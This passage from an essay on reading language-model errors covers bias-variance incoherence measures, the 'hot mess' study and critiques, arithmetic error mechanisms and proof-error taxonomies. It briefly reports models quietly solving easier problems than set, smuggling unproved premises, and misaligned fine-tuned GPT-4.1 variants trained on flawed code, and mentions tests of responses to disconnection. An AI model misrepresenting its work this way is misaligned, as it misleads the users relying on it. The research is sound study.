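A tester can also ask the same solver the same question repeatedly. Nora's misconception gives her the same wrong answer every time, while Tom's slips vary from one attempt to the next. Asking a child the same question thirty times would soon stop being a fair test because the child would remember earlier attempts, but a language model can start each attempt with no memory of the others. If the model's wrong answers vary between attempts, an apparent bug in a single run may be due to chance.

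### Splitting error into bias and variance

Statisticians split a solver's error into two parts. Bias measures how far the average answer is from the right one, and variance measures how widely individual answers spread around that average. For a multiple-choice question, write each answer as a list of numbers, with 1 for the chosen option and 0 for the others. Let *y* be the list for the right answer, *f* the list for one attempt, and *f̄* the average of *f* over many attempts. Then

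*y* − *f* = (*y* − *f̄*) + (*f̄* − *f*).

Squaring both sides gives the squares of the two brackets plus twice their product. The first bracket is the same on every attempt and the second averages zero, so the product averages zero as well. That leaves

average of |*y* − *f*|² = |*y* − *f̄*|² + average of |*f̄* − *f*|²,

or error = bias² + variance.

Suppose a model gives the right answer, A, 60 per cent of the time and otherwise always picks B. Each wrong attempt adds 1 for missing A and 1 for choosing B, so the average error is 0.4 × 2 = 0.8. The model's average answer is 0.6 for A and 0.4 for B, while the right answer is 1 for A and 0 for B, so bias² is 0.4² + 0.4² = 0.32. The variance is the remaining 0.48. Error-incoherence is the share of the error that comes from variance, here 0.48/0.8 = 0.6. For a whole test, it is the total variance over all the questions divided by the total error.

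Nora's error-incoherence on sums with different denominators is 0, since her answer to each of them never varies.

### Longer reasoning and less consistent mistakes

In *The Hot Mess of AI*, Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026) used this measure to ask whether capable AI systems will fail by consistently pursuing the wrong goal or by behaving erratically. They tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and several sizes of Qwen3. The tasks included MMLU, graduate-level science questions (GPQA), questions about the model's own safety (such as how it would respond to being disconnected), and SWE-bench, in which a model fixes bugs in real software.

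The study collected at least 30 attempts at each question. For GPQA and MMLU, it used ten different sets of example questions in the prompt and ran each version three times, so the variance partly reflects the choice of examples. A software repair has no single right answer, so the study recorded which of the program's automatic tests each attempt passed. Failing the same test on every attempt adds to the bias, while failing different tests on different attempts adds to the variance.

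Hägele and colleagues found that models' mistakes became less consistent as the models reasoned for longer or took more actions. Models reason for longer on harder questions, which could have explained the result, so the researchers also split the attempts at each question into a shorter and a longer half. The longer attempts were about as accurate as the shorter ones, but their error-incoherence was much higher. The researchers call the link between length and incoherence their most robust finding.

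*Another short critique of the Anthropic hot mess paper* suggests that answers may vary more after long reasoning because of the questions, not the model. A short argument may be able to reach only one or two of the four options in a multiple-choice question, while a long one could make a plausible case for any of them, so longer attempts would vary more no matter who made them. This is a fair objection to the claim that long reasoning makes models erratic. Whichever explanation is right, a single wrong answer after long reasoning is weaker evidence of a bug than one after short reasoning.

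Reasoning length had a different effect when the researchers set it. Allowing the models more reasoning improved their accuracy and slightly reduced error-incoherence in all but Sonnet 4. Averaging several attempts helped more. With o4-mini, averaging *E* attempts divided the variance by about *E* but did not change the bias. In the example above, averaging 32 attempts would cut the variance from 0.48 to 0.015, but bias² would still be 0.32.

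Model size had mixed effects. Larger Qwen3 models made fewer mistakes on MMLU. Their error-incoherence fell with size on easy questions but stayed level or rose on the hardest ones, though Hägele and colleagues describe the rise as noisy. They also trained small networks to imitate a step-by-step method for finding the lowest point of a mathematical surface. As these networks grew, bias fell faster than variance, so variance made up a larger share of the remaining error.

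### Why better models can score as more incoherent

Graham, Barsheshat and colleagues objected to the measure itself in *An Investigation of Model Coherence* (October 2026). Hägele and colleagues ran the squared-error version as a check, but their main results use a logarithmic version, which needs a different kind of average. This average multiplies the probabilities that an option received on each of n attempts and takes the nth root. A single zero would make the product zero, so the calculation replaces zeros with 10⁻¹².

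This average exaggerates small majorities. For the model that is right 60 per cent of the time, A gets (10⁻¹²)^0.4 = 10^−4.8 and B gets (10⁻¹²)^0.6 = 10^−7.2. A's figure is about 250 times larger, so rescaling the two to add up to 1 gives A a probability of 0.996. Almost no bias remains, and error-incoherence is close to 1 instead of 0.6. The same happens whenever the most common answer is clearly the right one.

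Graham and colleagues illustrated this with made-up counts of nine answers to a three-option question. The last column applies the squared-error formula to the same counts.

| Right answer A | Wrong answer B | Wrong answer C | Main measure | Squared-error version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 1 | 0 | 1.000 | 0.89 |
| 1 | 8 | 0 | 0.125 | 0.11 |
| 4 | 3 | 2 | 0.997 | 0.58 |
| 3 | 3 | 3 | 0.940 | 0.50 |

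The first two models each depart from their usual answer once in nine attempts, so they are equally steady, yet they score at opposite ends of the scale. The squared-error version avoids the exaggeration but has the same underlying problem. If a model chooses between two options and is right with probability *p*, its error is 2(1 − *p*) and its variance is 2*p*(1 − *p*), so its error-incoherence is *p*. When the model in the example improves from 60 to 90 per cent correct, its variance falls from 0.48 to 0.18, but its error falls further, from 0.8 to 0.2. Its error-incoherence therefore rises from 0.6 to 0.9, even though its answers have become steadier.

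The same can happen over a whole test. A test might have 100 questions, each asked ten times. A small model always gives the same wrong answer to 30 of them, is right eight times out of ten on another 20, and is always right on the rest. It makes 340 mistakes, of which 40 are departures from its usual answer, so it scores about 0.12 on the main measure. A larger model always gives the same wrong answer to only two questions, is right nine times out of ten on the 20 where the small model wavers, and is always right on the rest. It makes 40 mistakes, of which 20 are departures, so it scores 0.5, about four times as high as the small model, even though it wavers half as often.

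Graham and colleagues then calculated four other measures from the results for Qwen3, Gemma 3 and Llama 3, such as how often two attempts at the same question disagree. On the hardest fifth of MMLU, error-incoherence was higher for the largest model than for the smallest in two of the three families. But all four other measures were lower for the largest model in every family, and the result was the same on GPQA.

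The share is still useful. A model that is right eight times out of nine knows or can work out the answer, so its one mistake looks like a slip and can sensibly be counted as variance. The third row of the table is harder to defend, because a model that barely prefers the right answer gets almost the same score. Error-incoherence describes the kind of mistakes that remain, although the word "incoherence" suggests that it measures how erratic a model is.

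The critique does not overturn the finding about length. Questions that took longer reasoning had more total error, and variance made up a larger share of it, so variance must have grown faster than total error. Improved accuracy can't explain that, because accuracy on those questions was lower.

Hägele and colleagues do not appear to have replied to Graham and colleagues, but they answered an earlier critique. *Anthropic's hot mess paper overstates its case* objected that they had emphasised the few experiments in which larger models scored as more incoherent, and pointed out that a broken model that always gives the same answer would count as perfectly coherent. Jascha Sohl-Dickstein, a senior author on the hot mess paper, agreed about the broken model but replied that the measure concerns the make-up of the error, not its size. He added that the effect of model size was complex, while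 the effect of length was "extremely robust". Another of the researchers conceded that the term "coherence" had caused confusion and suggested "cross-sample error-consistency" as more precise.

### Ambiguity and indifference

Graham and colleagues objected more broadly to studies that treat varying answers as a sign of confusion. A sensible solver may vary its answers because the question is ambiguous or because it has no preference among the answers.

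*The Role of Ambiguity in Error Prediction via Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) gives the example of a question about how many levels a certain video game has, which could mean all 256 or only the 21 before the difficulty stops increasing. A program that treated varied answers as a sign of error estimated a 73.8 per cent chance that a model was wrong on this question, although both answers were valid. *Why Don't You Know?* (2026) found that a model may also give stable answers to an unclear question because it keeps to one reading, which makes the answer look more certain than it should.

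Indifference matters most when a test forces a choice. Graham and colleagues describe an experiment that made models choose between saving people from one country or another. A model with no preference still has to name a country, and its answer may depend on a trivial detail of the wording. When other researchers added a neutral option to similar comparisons, GPT-4o chose it every time.

We can test for a preference by improving an option as well as by repeating a question. A model that prefers one option to another should prefer it at least as strongly after it is improved. *Incoherent Values?* (2026) tested 16 models by improving options step by step and found that, on average, only 58 per cent of comparisons moved in the right direction at every step. Larger models were not reliably better.

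For their own test, Graham and colleagues wrote 175 short questions that they thought had only one reasonable interpretation and either high stakes or a clear answer. In one, someone who has had four beers in two hours feels fine and wants to drive home. The models gave free-form answers, so they could explain why a question was unclear, and a model that did so every time would count as consistent.

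Each model answered each question 20 times. Claude Opus 4.8 then sorted the 20 answers into positions that no one could sincerely hold together. If *p_k* is the share of answers in position *k*, the spread is

*H* = −Σ *p_k* log *p_k*,

and *e*^*H* is the effective number of positions. Twenty compatible answers give 1, an even split between two positions gives 2, and a single dissenting answer out of 20 gives 1.22.

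The 16 leading models from OpenAI and Anthropic averaged about 1.06, roughly the average if three in ten questions had one dissenting answer and the rest had none. Graham and colleagues conclude that some of the inconsistency in earlier studies may really have been ambiguity or indifference.

Versions of GPT-4.1 fine-tuned on narrow material did much worse. One was trained on code with hidden security flaws, and it averaged about 2.4 positions. When asked 20 times who it was, it gave five incompatible descriptions of itself, while the original GPT-4.1 gave one. Another was trained on answers that together matched Adolf Hitler's biography. It often named Hitler when asked who it was, but it was just as likely to name him when users asked who *they* were. It had probably learned to bring up Hitler whenever identity was mentioned. A tester who asked only the first question could have wrongly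 concluded that the model had a stable false belief about who it was.

The retrained models show that the test can detect inconsistency. The low scores of the leading models are less informative, because developers train them heavily on questions about safety and good conduct, and Graham and colleagues acknowledge that this may favour them. Most of the models also answered without a separate reasoning phase, so the results provide little evidence about mistakes after long reasoning. The test also did not measure whether the positions were correct, so a model that told the drinker to drive home all 20 times would have scored a perfect 1.

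### Stable mistakes without a misconception

Stable wrong answers are common on difficult questions. In *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, Ding (2026) analysed results from 53 students who had each put questions to models 50 times. GPT-4.1 gave the same answer at least 80 per cent of the time in 77 per cent of the GPQA results, and 48 per cent of those stable answers were wrong. On 28 per cent of the questions, it was consistently wrong for every student who tried them, although the students wrote their own prompts. GPT-4.1-mini was less consistent and slightly more accurate.

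Ding found that some of this stability came from the position of the options, so a model might keep answering C partly because it favours the third place in a list. Shuffling the options exposes this, since a model with a real misconception should still choose the same wrong answer when its letter changes. Ding also suggests that training a model to be an assistant may concentrate its answers on one option without making that option more likely to be right.

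*MortarBench* (2026), a test of AI agents that process mortgage applications, concludes from stable failures that false beliefs cause the overwhelming majority of the errors. The test poses each question twice, with a different set of documents each time. One version of Gemini was 10.7 times as likely to get a question wrong with the second set if it had got it wrong with the first, and the ratios for other models ranged from 3.0 to 6.8.

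The ratios don't support this because a mix of easy and hard questions can produce them, as it can with error consistency. Suppose a model fails 1 per cent of the time on nine-tenths of the questions and half the time on the rest, with every mistake independent. It would then be about 12 times as likely to get a question wrong the second time if it got it wrong the first time than if it got it right, even though it holds no false belief. How often the second wrong answer was the same as the first would be better evidence.

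Even when a model keeps making the same kind of mistake, the cause doesn't have to be a false belief. In *VLMs Trace Without Tracking*, Hong, Kim and colleagues (2026) asked models that can read images to follow a spiral line and list the eight coloured dots along it in order. People almost never failed, but GPT-5.4's accuracy fell from 94.7 to 20.3 per cent as the spiral's turns moved closer together. In most of the models, a growing share of the failures involved jumping to a dot on the next turn out and continuing from there.

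A false idea about spirals should cause the same mistake however far apart the turns are, so this looks more like an optical illusion than a misconception.

Other stable mistakes are falsehoods copied from the training data, as *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) notes. A stable mistake is not a chance slip, but a tester still has to vary the wording, the order of the options and the familiarity of the example to find out what causes it.

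*Latent Coherence* (2026) looks for stable faults in a model's probability judgements, which a tester can do without an answer key. Suppose a model puts the chance of a rail strike at 50 per cent, and the chance of a delay at 80 per cent with a strike and 20 per cent without one. It should then put the overall chance of a delay at 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2, or 50 per cent. If it answers 70 per cent under three different wordings of the question, the inconsistency is stable. If it answers 40, 50 and 60 per cent, the changes in wording probably caused the errors.

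Varying answers can also have a stable cause. The pupil who can't borrow from a zero, for example, gets round the problem in three different ways. If she gave each of the three wrong answers equally often, a third of her squared error would count as variance. The variance would be the same if the answers had nothing in common, but a tester who read them could see that they are related.

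## Do mistakes identify the procedure inside the model?

Researchers can look inside some language models to check a method they have inferred from the model's mistakes, which a teacher can't do with a pupil. Arithmetic has been a common test case.

### Two ways to get a long sum wrong

In *AI-rithmetic*, Bie, Dick and colleagues (2026) gave seven models prompts of the form "What is A + B? Write just the answer." The numbers had from 1 to 100 digits, with 100 sums at each length. All the models made more mistakes as the numbers got longer, except a version of Gemini 2.5 Pro that could run code. Most of the mistakes were of two kinds.

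One kind of error is misalignment, in which the model adds the numbers as if one of them had shifted sideways. The sum of 555,555 and 123,456 is 679,011. A model that shifts the first number one place to the left adds 5,555,550 and 123,456 instead, and gets 5,679,006. Bie and colleagues counted an answer as misaligned if its first six digits matched those of a sum with one number shifted by up to ten places. A random answer would pass that test about once in 50,000 tries.

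The other is a wrong carry in a borderline column, one that adds up to 9 or 10 (including any carry into it). In 436 + 243 = 679, the units add up to 9, so nothing carries, and a model that carries anyway writes 689. In 437 + 243 = 680, the units add up to 10, and a model that misses the carry writes 670. Bie and colleagues checked whether the leftmost wrong digit was one too high when the column to its right added up to 9, or one too low when that column added up to 10. If a model were off by one in random places, only about a tenth of its errors would fit this pattern.

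Together, the two kinds explained 92.4 per cent of Gemini 2.5 Pro's errors, 87.9 per cent of Claude Opus 4.1's and 62.9 per cent of GPT-5's. Most of Claude's mistakes were wrong carries, while most of Gemini's and GPT-5's were misalignments.

The carry errors behaved much like independent slips. If a model independently gets each borderline carry wrong with probability *p*, it gets all *n* right with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. For sums with exactly 15 borderline carries, Bie and colleagues counted how many each model got right before its first carry error. The counts were often close to what independent slips would produce, especially for Gemma 3, though several models were less likely to slip on the last borderline carry.

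Misalignment depends partly on how a model splits numbers into tokens. GPT-5 receives digits in groups of three, counted from the left, and was more accurate when this left no shorter group of one or two digits at the end. When GPT-4o and Claude Opus 4.1, which also seem to use groups of three, misaligned a number, they most often shifted it by three places. The Gemini and Gemma models, which receive digits one at a time, most often shifted it by one. Grouping can't be the whole cause, because the models that receive single digits misaligned numbers more often overall.

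*Tokenization counts* (Singh and Strouse, 2024) had already shown how much the grouping of digits could matter in older models. GPT-3.5 received 8302080 as 830, 208 and 0. Writing the number as 8,302,080 changed the groups to 8, 302 and 080, which line up with the thousands and millions. On sums of seven- to nine-digit numbers, commas raised GPT-3.5's accuracy from 75.6 to 97.8 per cent and GPT-4's from 84.4 to 98.9 per cent. Other separators, such as #, worked about as well, so the improvement wasn't merely due to numbers with commas being common online.

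When numbers were written without commas, GPT-3.5 got only 8 per cent of sums right if the answer had more digits than either number being added. Nearly all its wrong answers had the first three digits right and the fourth wrong. Singh and Strouse thought this regularity suggested that the model was using a systematic method rather than loosely matching remembered sums. But the wrong fourth digit varied widely, and the pattern disappeared when the same sums were written with commas. The position of the error therefore depended on both the model and the number format, and it was weak evidence of what the model knew about addition.

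### Noise around a correct procedure

Raju and Netrapalli (2026), in *A Model of Errors in Transformers*, think many errors on long, repetitive tasks come from small inaccuracies that build up around a correct procedure. At each step of a sum, a model needs only a few digits, but it also gives a little attention to irrelevant ones. The longer the task, the more this distorts its internal state, and once the distortion passes a threshold the model writes a wrong token. If *c* is the length of the task, the chance of a completely correct answer is

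*a* = γ(*q*/2, *q*/(2*rc*²)) / Γ(*q*/2),

where Γ is the gamma function and γ is the incomplete gamma function. The formula gives the probability that the sum of *q* squared random errors stays below a limit, *q*/(*rc*²), which shrinks as the task gets longer. Here *r* is the noise level, and *q* is roughly the number of directions in which the model can go wrong, such as the number of plausible wrong digits.

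When *q* is 2, the formula simplifies to *a* = 1 − exp(−1/(*rc*²)). The table compares the accuracy this gives when *r* is 0.0001 with the accuracy of a solver that has an independent 0.46 per cent chance of making an error at each step.

| Length of task | Accumulated noise (%) | Independent slips (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | 100 | 89 |
| 50 | 98 | 80 |
| 100 | 63 | 63 |
| 200 | 22 | 40 |

Accumulated noise barely affects the answers at first, then quickly makes them wrong. Someone who tested only lengths 25 and 200 might think the solver had lost an ability somewhere in between.

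Raju and Netrapalli tested the formula on Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1 with about 200,000 prompts. The eight tasks were reversing lists, applying a chain of simple calculations, choosing non-adjacent numbers from a list to get the largest sum, the Tower of Hanoi puzzle, multiplication, ordinary addition, addition by prescribed steps and binary addition. The formula fitted most of the results well, though it overestimated Flash's accuracy on short lists.

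The formula failed completely for Gemini 2.5 Pro on ordinary addition. Raju and Netrapalli suspected that Pro used different methods for numbers of different lengths, so they wrote a new prompt that avoided the word "addition" and told the model to split the numbers into digits, reverse them, pair them up, add each pair and handle the carries. Pro's accuracy then followed the formula. The misalignments that Bie and colleagues found may partly explain the original failure, since shifting a whole number sideways isn't a gradual build-up of noise. The fit on the prescribed steps is also imperfect, because the best value of *q* for Pro was 0.56, and the number of directions in which a model can go wrong can't be a fraction.

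Raju and Netrapalli report that the assumption that errors are independent fits their data poorly, whereas Bie and colleagues found that it describes carry errors fairly well. Raju and Netrapalli looked at how overall accuracy changed with length, while Bie and colleagues held the number of borderline carries fixed and looked at where the first error fell. Carry errors could be independent even though the total error, which may include other kinds of mistakes, doesn't follow the same formula.

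If stray attention causes the errors, labelling each digit with its place should help. Raju and Netrapalli had Flash turn numbers into polynomials before multiplying, so that 34 became 3*x* + 4. Flash then did better than Pro did with an ordinary prompt. In the same prompt, they also told Flash to check its conversions carefully, so the labels may not fully explain the result.

### The dispute over a "collapse of reasoning"

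The noise account is partly a reply to *The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, 2025), the Apple study whose results Bubeck dismissed. The study tested reasoning models, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini, on progressively larger versions of four puzzles. In one, the Tower of Hanoi, the solver moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. A stack of *n* disks takes at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves, so ten disks take at least 1,023.

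Accuracy fell to about zero on every puzzle beyond a certain puzzle size. Near that size, the models also began to write less reasoning, although they had plenty of room to write more. Giving them an explicit algorithm didn't help. Shojaee and colleagues concluded that the models had not developed problem-solving abilities that generalise.

In *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, Lawsen (2025) replied that the tests had confused the ability to reason with the ability to write out a long answer. Some models stopped partway through the Tower of Hanoi moves and explained that the list would be too long. Some of the river-crossing puzzles had no solution, because the boat was too small for six or more pairs of people, but the models still scored zero on them. When Lawsen asked for a program that would print the solution for 15 disks, several models nearly always wrote a correct one.

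The impossible puzzles are a clear error in the test, but the rest of Lawsen's reply is weaker. Lawsen ran only a few trials, and a program for the Tower of Hanoi is a standard textbook exercise, so a fluent imitator could supply one. Lawsen also calculated that the models had room to write out the moves for 12 or 13 disks, but most of them failed before reaching nine. Lawsen attributes this to the models misjudging how much they could write.

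Raju and Netrapalli's version of the puzzle avoids some of these problems. They gave the disks random labels to rule out memorised solutions, supplied a simple rule for finding each move and asked only for the first *c* moves. Accuracy still fell as *c* grew, and it followed their formula. Since the models didn't have to plan, Raju and Netrapalli attribute the fall to accumulated errors.

Yet Shojaee and colleagues had also found that models fail even when given the algorithm, and took this as evidence of a limitation in reasoning. Both sides agree that these models couldn't carry out a long procedure exactly. Even a solver that gets 99.9 per cent of moves right has only a 36 per cent chance of completing all 1,023, and few would deny that such a solver understands the puzzle. The formula can't show whether the models were solvers of this kind, because it uses only whether the whole answer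 was right. The wrong moves would be better evidence. A solver that knows the procedure but occasionally slips should make long runs of correct moves before its first error, and should often continue correctly if someone repairs the error, while a solver with no working procedure should soon go wrong again.

### Inside the models

Some of the internal evidence doesn't look like a correct procedure. In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) examined how Llama 3, Pythia and GPT-J answer short arithmetic problems such as 226 − 68 in one step. They traced the answers to a small set of neurons, the individual units of the network. Each neuron responds to a simple pattern, and many directly raise the scores of answers that fit it. One neuron in Llama 3, for instance, responds to subtractions whose result is between 150 and 180. No single neuron works out 158, but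 their combined effect gives it the highest score. The researchers call this a "bag of heuristics".

They tested the idea by switching off all the neurons for one pattern at a time. Accuracy on sums with that pattern fell by an average of 29 percentage points, from about 95 per cent, and fell less on other sums. When Llama 3 got a sum wrong, it still had relevant neurons, but together they gave the correct answer slightly less support than they did on sums it got right. Such a mistake comes from many small contributions that fell short, so a search for a faulty rule behind it would find nothing.

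This contradicts the noise account less directly than it seems to. The models that Raju and Netrapalli tested wrote out intermediate steps. A model could follow a correct written procedure for a long sum and still use a bag of heuristics for the small sums within it, such as 7 + 5. Nikankin and colleagues also point out that their models read numbers up to a limit (1,000 in Llama 3) as single tokens, and that models that read each digit separately might work differently.

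Qwen3-4B does read separate digits. In *The Shape of Addition*, Wen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) studied it on 10,000 sums of three ten-digit numbers, and they argue that it keeps a continuous estimate of the carry into each column. The correct value is the total of the digits in the nearest column to the right divided by 10, plus the next column's total divided by 100, and so on. In 123 + 392 + 136, the tens add up to 14 and the units to 11, so the value for the hundreds column is 1.4 + 0.11 = 1.51. Dropping the fraction gives the true carry, 1.

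If the model's estimate is slightly noisy, it can cause an error when the true value is near a whole number, but not when it is 1.51. Wen and colleagues estimated the typical noise at 0.05. If the next two columns add up to 9 and 8, the value is 0.98, and that noise would push it over 1 about a third of the time. The errors did cluster around whole numbers, and the predicted curve had an R² of 0.80, where 1 is a perfect fit.

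The borderline carries in the study by Bie and colleagues occur exactly where this account predicts errors. With two numbers, a column that sums to 9 gives a value between 0.9 and 1, and a column that sums to 10 gives a value between 1 and 1.1. Claude and Gemini might therefore use a noisy estimate too, though the match in their errors doesn't prove it.

Networks can also learn exact addition. Quirke, Neo and Barez (2024), in *Understanding Addition and Subtraction in Transformers*, trained 46 small networks on addition, subtraction or both, with extra practice on long chains of carries. When tested, 29 of them made fewer than ten mistakes in a million questions. Of these, the ones that could add marked each column as "carry", "no carry" or "uncertain" (if its digits added up to 9), then used the columns further right to settle the uncertain ones. Quirke and colleagues don't claim that large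 models work this way. They cite an analysis of Claude 3.5 Haiku that found a mixture of lookup tables and rough estimates of size.

### Different procedures, similar mistakes

An earlier one-layer network had a real bug. It checked whether the neighbouring column produced a carry by itself but couldn't pass a carry through a column whose digits add up to 9, so it answered 555 + 446 with 0901 instead of 1001.

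Missing carries can also come from damage to a correct procedure. Kruthoff (2024), in *Carrying over Algorithm in Transformers*, trained two-layer networks that added three-digit numbers perfectly, then removed the final processing block. Digits that didn't need a carry were still nearly always right. Of the digits that did need one, 86 to 100 per cent were exactly one too low, depending on the type of sum.

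The next table compares three solvers. The first never carries, like Kruthoff's damaged networks, the second has the one-layer network's bug, and the third has a noisy carry estimate.

| Sum | Correct answer | Never carries | Checks only the neighbouring column | Noisy estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 436 + 243 | 679 | 679 | 679 | 679 or 689 |
| 437 + 243 | 680 | 670 | 680 | 680 or 670 |
| 555 + 446 | 1001 | 991 | 901 | 1001, 901 or others |

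The test that Bie and colleagues used would put 689, 670, 991 and 901 in the same category, although they can come from three different procedures. The category is useful for finding where models go wrong, but it doesn't identify the cause. In this case, testing more sums would identify it, because only the noisy solver adds unneeded carries and only the solver that never carries gets 437 + 243 wrong every time.

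Other errors are harder to interpret. In *Separators Make Carry Propagation Learnable*, Satariyan, Cousin and Biau (2026) trained small networks to multiply two four-digit numbers without writing any steps. With a space between the digits, the best network got 89 per cent of the answers exactly right, compared with 1 per cent without spaces. The best network's wrong digits were almost always off by one. We can't tell from these digits alone whether the network misjudged the carry by one. It represents the digits 0 to 9 as points around a circle, so a small error in position would give a neighbouring digit even if the carry was right.

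The noise formula has the same weakness. Raju and Netrapalli assumed that the typical error grows in proportion to the length of the task, as it would if individual errors tended to go in the same direction. If individual errors were unrelated, the typical error would grow with the square root of the length. Both versions of the formula fitted the data equally well on average. Raju and Netrapalli chose the first because its values of *q* were easier to interpret, which is a reasonable preference but not evidence about what happens inside the model.

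The same model can also make different kinds of mistakes in different columns of an answer. Long multiplication ends with an addition, so it could produce the carry errors that Wen and colleagues found. Bolton, Tilaye and Day (2026), in *Close enough?*, looked for them in five small models, using 16,991 multiplication problems. For Qwen3.5-2B, the noisy-carry curve predicted the errors worse than a flat line. When this model got the tens digit wrong, the wrong digit and the correct one were both odd or both even 92.7 per cent of the time, compared with 44 per cent for random wrong digits. For 47 × 36 = 1,692, it would be much more likely to replace the 9 with a 7 than with an 8. In the ten-thousands and hundred-thousands columns, though, most of its wrong digits were off by one.

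Bolton and colleagues suggest that the model stores a digit's parity (odd or even) more reliably than the digit itself, but they haven't yet tested this inside the model. The pattern was weaker in the smaller Qwen3.5-0.8B, at 69.5 per cent, although that model was slightly more accurate overall. It was absent in Llama and Gemma models, but these got so few problems right that they may often have been guessing.

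### What changing the inside of a model adds

When two explanations predict the same wrong answers, researchers can test one by changing the part of the model that would cause the errors if that explanation were right. Wen and colleagues found a direction in Qwen's internal activity that separated one carry value from the next. When they pushed the activity along it, the model's answer changed to the neighbouring digit. States near a boundary between carry values flipped after a smaller push than states far from one, as the noisy-carry account predicts.

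They also trained simple programs to read the column total and the carry estimate from the model's activity, and replaced the model's digit when it didn't fit the two readings. This corrected 30 per cent of the wrong digits and spoiled about 2 per cent of the right ones. In a stricter version, supplying the true carry raised accuracy to 96.0 per cent, while supplying the true column total raised it only to 90.5 per cent, so the carry was the larger source of error. The corrections showed more directly than any collection of wrong answers could that the model often held the information it needed.

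Satariyan and colleagues copied activity between pairs of problems with the same column total but different carries. For one middle column, the digit changed to fit the other problem's carry in up to 84 per cent of cases. The copied activity clearly affected the answer, but it might have held either the carry or the column total with the carry already added. The experiment couldn't distinguish these because each pair had the same column total.

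Interventions can also miss important parts of a network. Quirke and colleagues found groups of attention heads that did the same job, so switching off any one of them made little difference. Their map of one network left out about ten important parts for this reason. Nikankin and colleagues warn that they sorted neurons into patterns people would recognise, which may not be the patterns that matter for the model's computation. As with the content-sensitive attention heads, showing that a part affects the answers is easier than showing what it does.

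Researchers outside the companies can't do any of this to Claude, GPT or Gemini, because they can see only the models' outputs. The large models in these studies date from 2025 or earlier, and current models may fail at different lengths or in different ways. Current models also often don't need to add long numbers unaided, because they can write and run a program. Gemini 2.5 Pro made few errors when it could do this. The remaining errors came from not using the program or from miscopying its result, so they reveal almost nothing about how the model adds.

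## Classifying mistakes in open-ended answers

A tester can check a sum digit by digit, but essays, proofs and worked solutions are harder to mark. They can contain kinds of mistakes that nobody listed in advance, one early mistake can cause several later ones, and a correct conclusion can rest on a false step.

Solutions with correct answers fairly often contain false steps. Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues (2026), in *The Answer Is Not the Argument*, had GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each write numbered solutions to 79 hard physics questions. The models reached the right answer in 154 of the 237 solutions, but 24 of those 154 contained a false step that checking only the final answer would have missed.

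Researchers who want to know more than whether the final answer is right often sort each mistake into a fixed set of categories, called an error taxonomy. They have to decide which step to mark and which categories to use, then check whether other people would label the same answers the same way.

### Finding the first fault

Suppose a shop raises the price of a £100 coat by 20 per cent and then cuts the new price by 20 per cent. Asked how the final price compares with the original, a model writes:

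1. The rise adds 20 per cent of £100, or 20p, which makes £120.
2. The cut is also 20 per cent, so it takes off the same amount, £20.
3. £120 − £20 = £100.
4. The coat costs the same as it did at the start.

The cut should be 20 per cent of £120, or £24, which brings the coat to £96. The mistake is in step 2. Step 3 subtracts correctly and step 4 follows from it, so marking them wrong as well would count one mistake three times. Many researchers therefore mark only the first mistake. *FaithSieve* (2026) traces this approach to BIG-Bench Mistake, a benchmark that asks models to find the first mistake in a piece of reasoning.

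Which step counts as the first fault depends on the definition. Yeadon and colleagues mark the earliest step that commits to a false claim, including any incorrect numerical statement, so they would mark step 1 for writing 20p instead of £20. *FaithSieve* looks for the earliest step that makes a proof mathematically unreliable, which is more naturally step 2, because the model went on to use the correct figure of £120. The definition also needs to cover abandoned approaches, which Yeadon and colleagues count as errors only if they include a false claim.

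In *AdvancedMathBench* (Kong, Wu and colleagues, 2026), experts read each proof to the end instead of marking only the first error, because models' proofs often contain small slips before a more serious failure. The experts separated recoverable errors from fatal ones that invalidate the whole argument.

A long proof can also contain several errors. *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification* (2026) uses proofs from First Proof, a project in which mathematicians gave AI systems problems from their own research. Referees found 24 errors in 13 of 16 AI-written proofs. Keeping only the first error in each proof would have discarded 11 of them.

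### Choosing the categories

One way to choose categories is to start from a theory of what a solver has to do. *MMErroR* (Shi, Xie and colleagues, 2026) does this for questions about pictures. A solver has to see the picture correctly, understand the question, apply the right knowledge and reason from it, so the paper uses four categories, one for failures at each of these tasks.

The alternative is to read a collection of failures and group the ones that look alike. Banerjee and Bhattacharjee (2026), in *Failure Modes of Large Language Models on Research-Level Mathematics*, started from comments that mathematicians had written on AI systems' attempts at the first ten First Proof problems. They found four kinds of failure:

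- inventing a paper or a theorem;
- "premise smuggling", or presenting an unproved claim that the argument depends on as if it were background knowledge;
- quietly solving an easier problem than the one set;
- taking steps that each work separately, without checking that they fit together.

The researchers then examined eight proofs by Gemini 2.5 Flash. All eight contained a smuggled premise, and none contained a confirmed invention. Checking citations, a popular remedy for false claims, would therefore have missed the main fault in every proof. But the sample is tiny and covers only three problems, which the researchers chose because the comments linked them to invention or smuggling. The comments also described stronger models inventing sources, so the mix of errors may depend on the model.

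For *Proof or Bluff?* (2025), Petrov, Dekoninck and colleagues had former olympiad contestants and national-team finalists mark 11 models' answers to that year's USA Mathematical Olympiad. The markers classified the first mistake in each answer as faulty logic, an unjustified assumption, a lack of creativity (choosing a fundamentally wrong approach), or an error in algebra or arithmetic. Faulty logic was the most common, while most models calculated well. Models often tried the same wrong approach on all four attempts at a problem. No model scored above about 30 per cent. Newer models do much better, so the mix of mistakes has probably changed.

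### Whether people choose the same labels

At least two people should label the same answers independently, because a category means little if its use depends on who applies it. They will sometimes agree by chance, and kappa (κ) corrects for this, as it does in error consistency. Suppose two people each label half of all mistakes "logic", 30 per cent "assumption" and 20 per cent "arithmetic". They would agree 0.5² + 0.3² + 0.2² = 38 per cent of the time by chance, so agreeing on 69 per cent of mistakes gives a κ of only 0.5.

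Yeadon and colleagues tested their method on 18 solutions with six annotators. The table shows how often pairs of annotators agreed, without a correction for chance.

| Judgement | Agreement (%) |
|---|---|
| Whether the final answer is right | 93.0 |
| Whether the solution contains an error | 85.9 |
| Which step is the first false one, to within one step | 64.3 |
| Exactly which step is the first false one | 43.4 |

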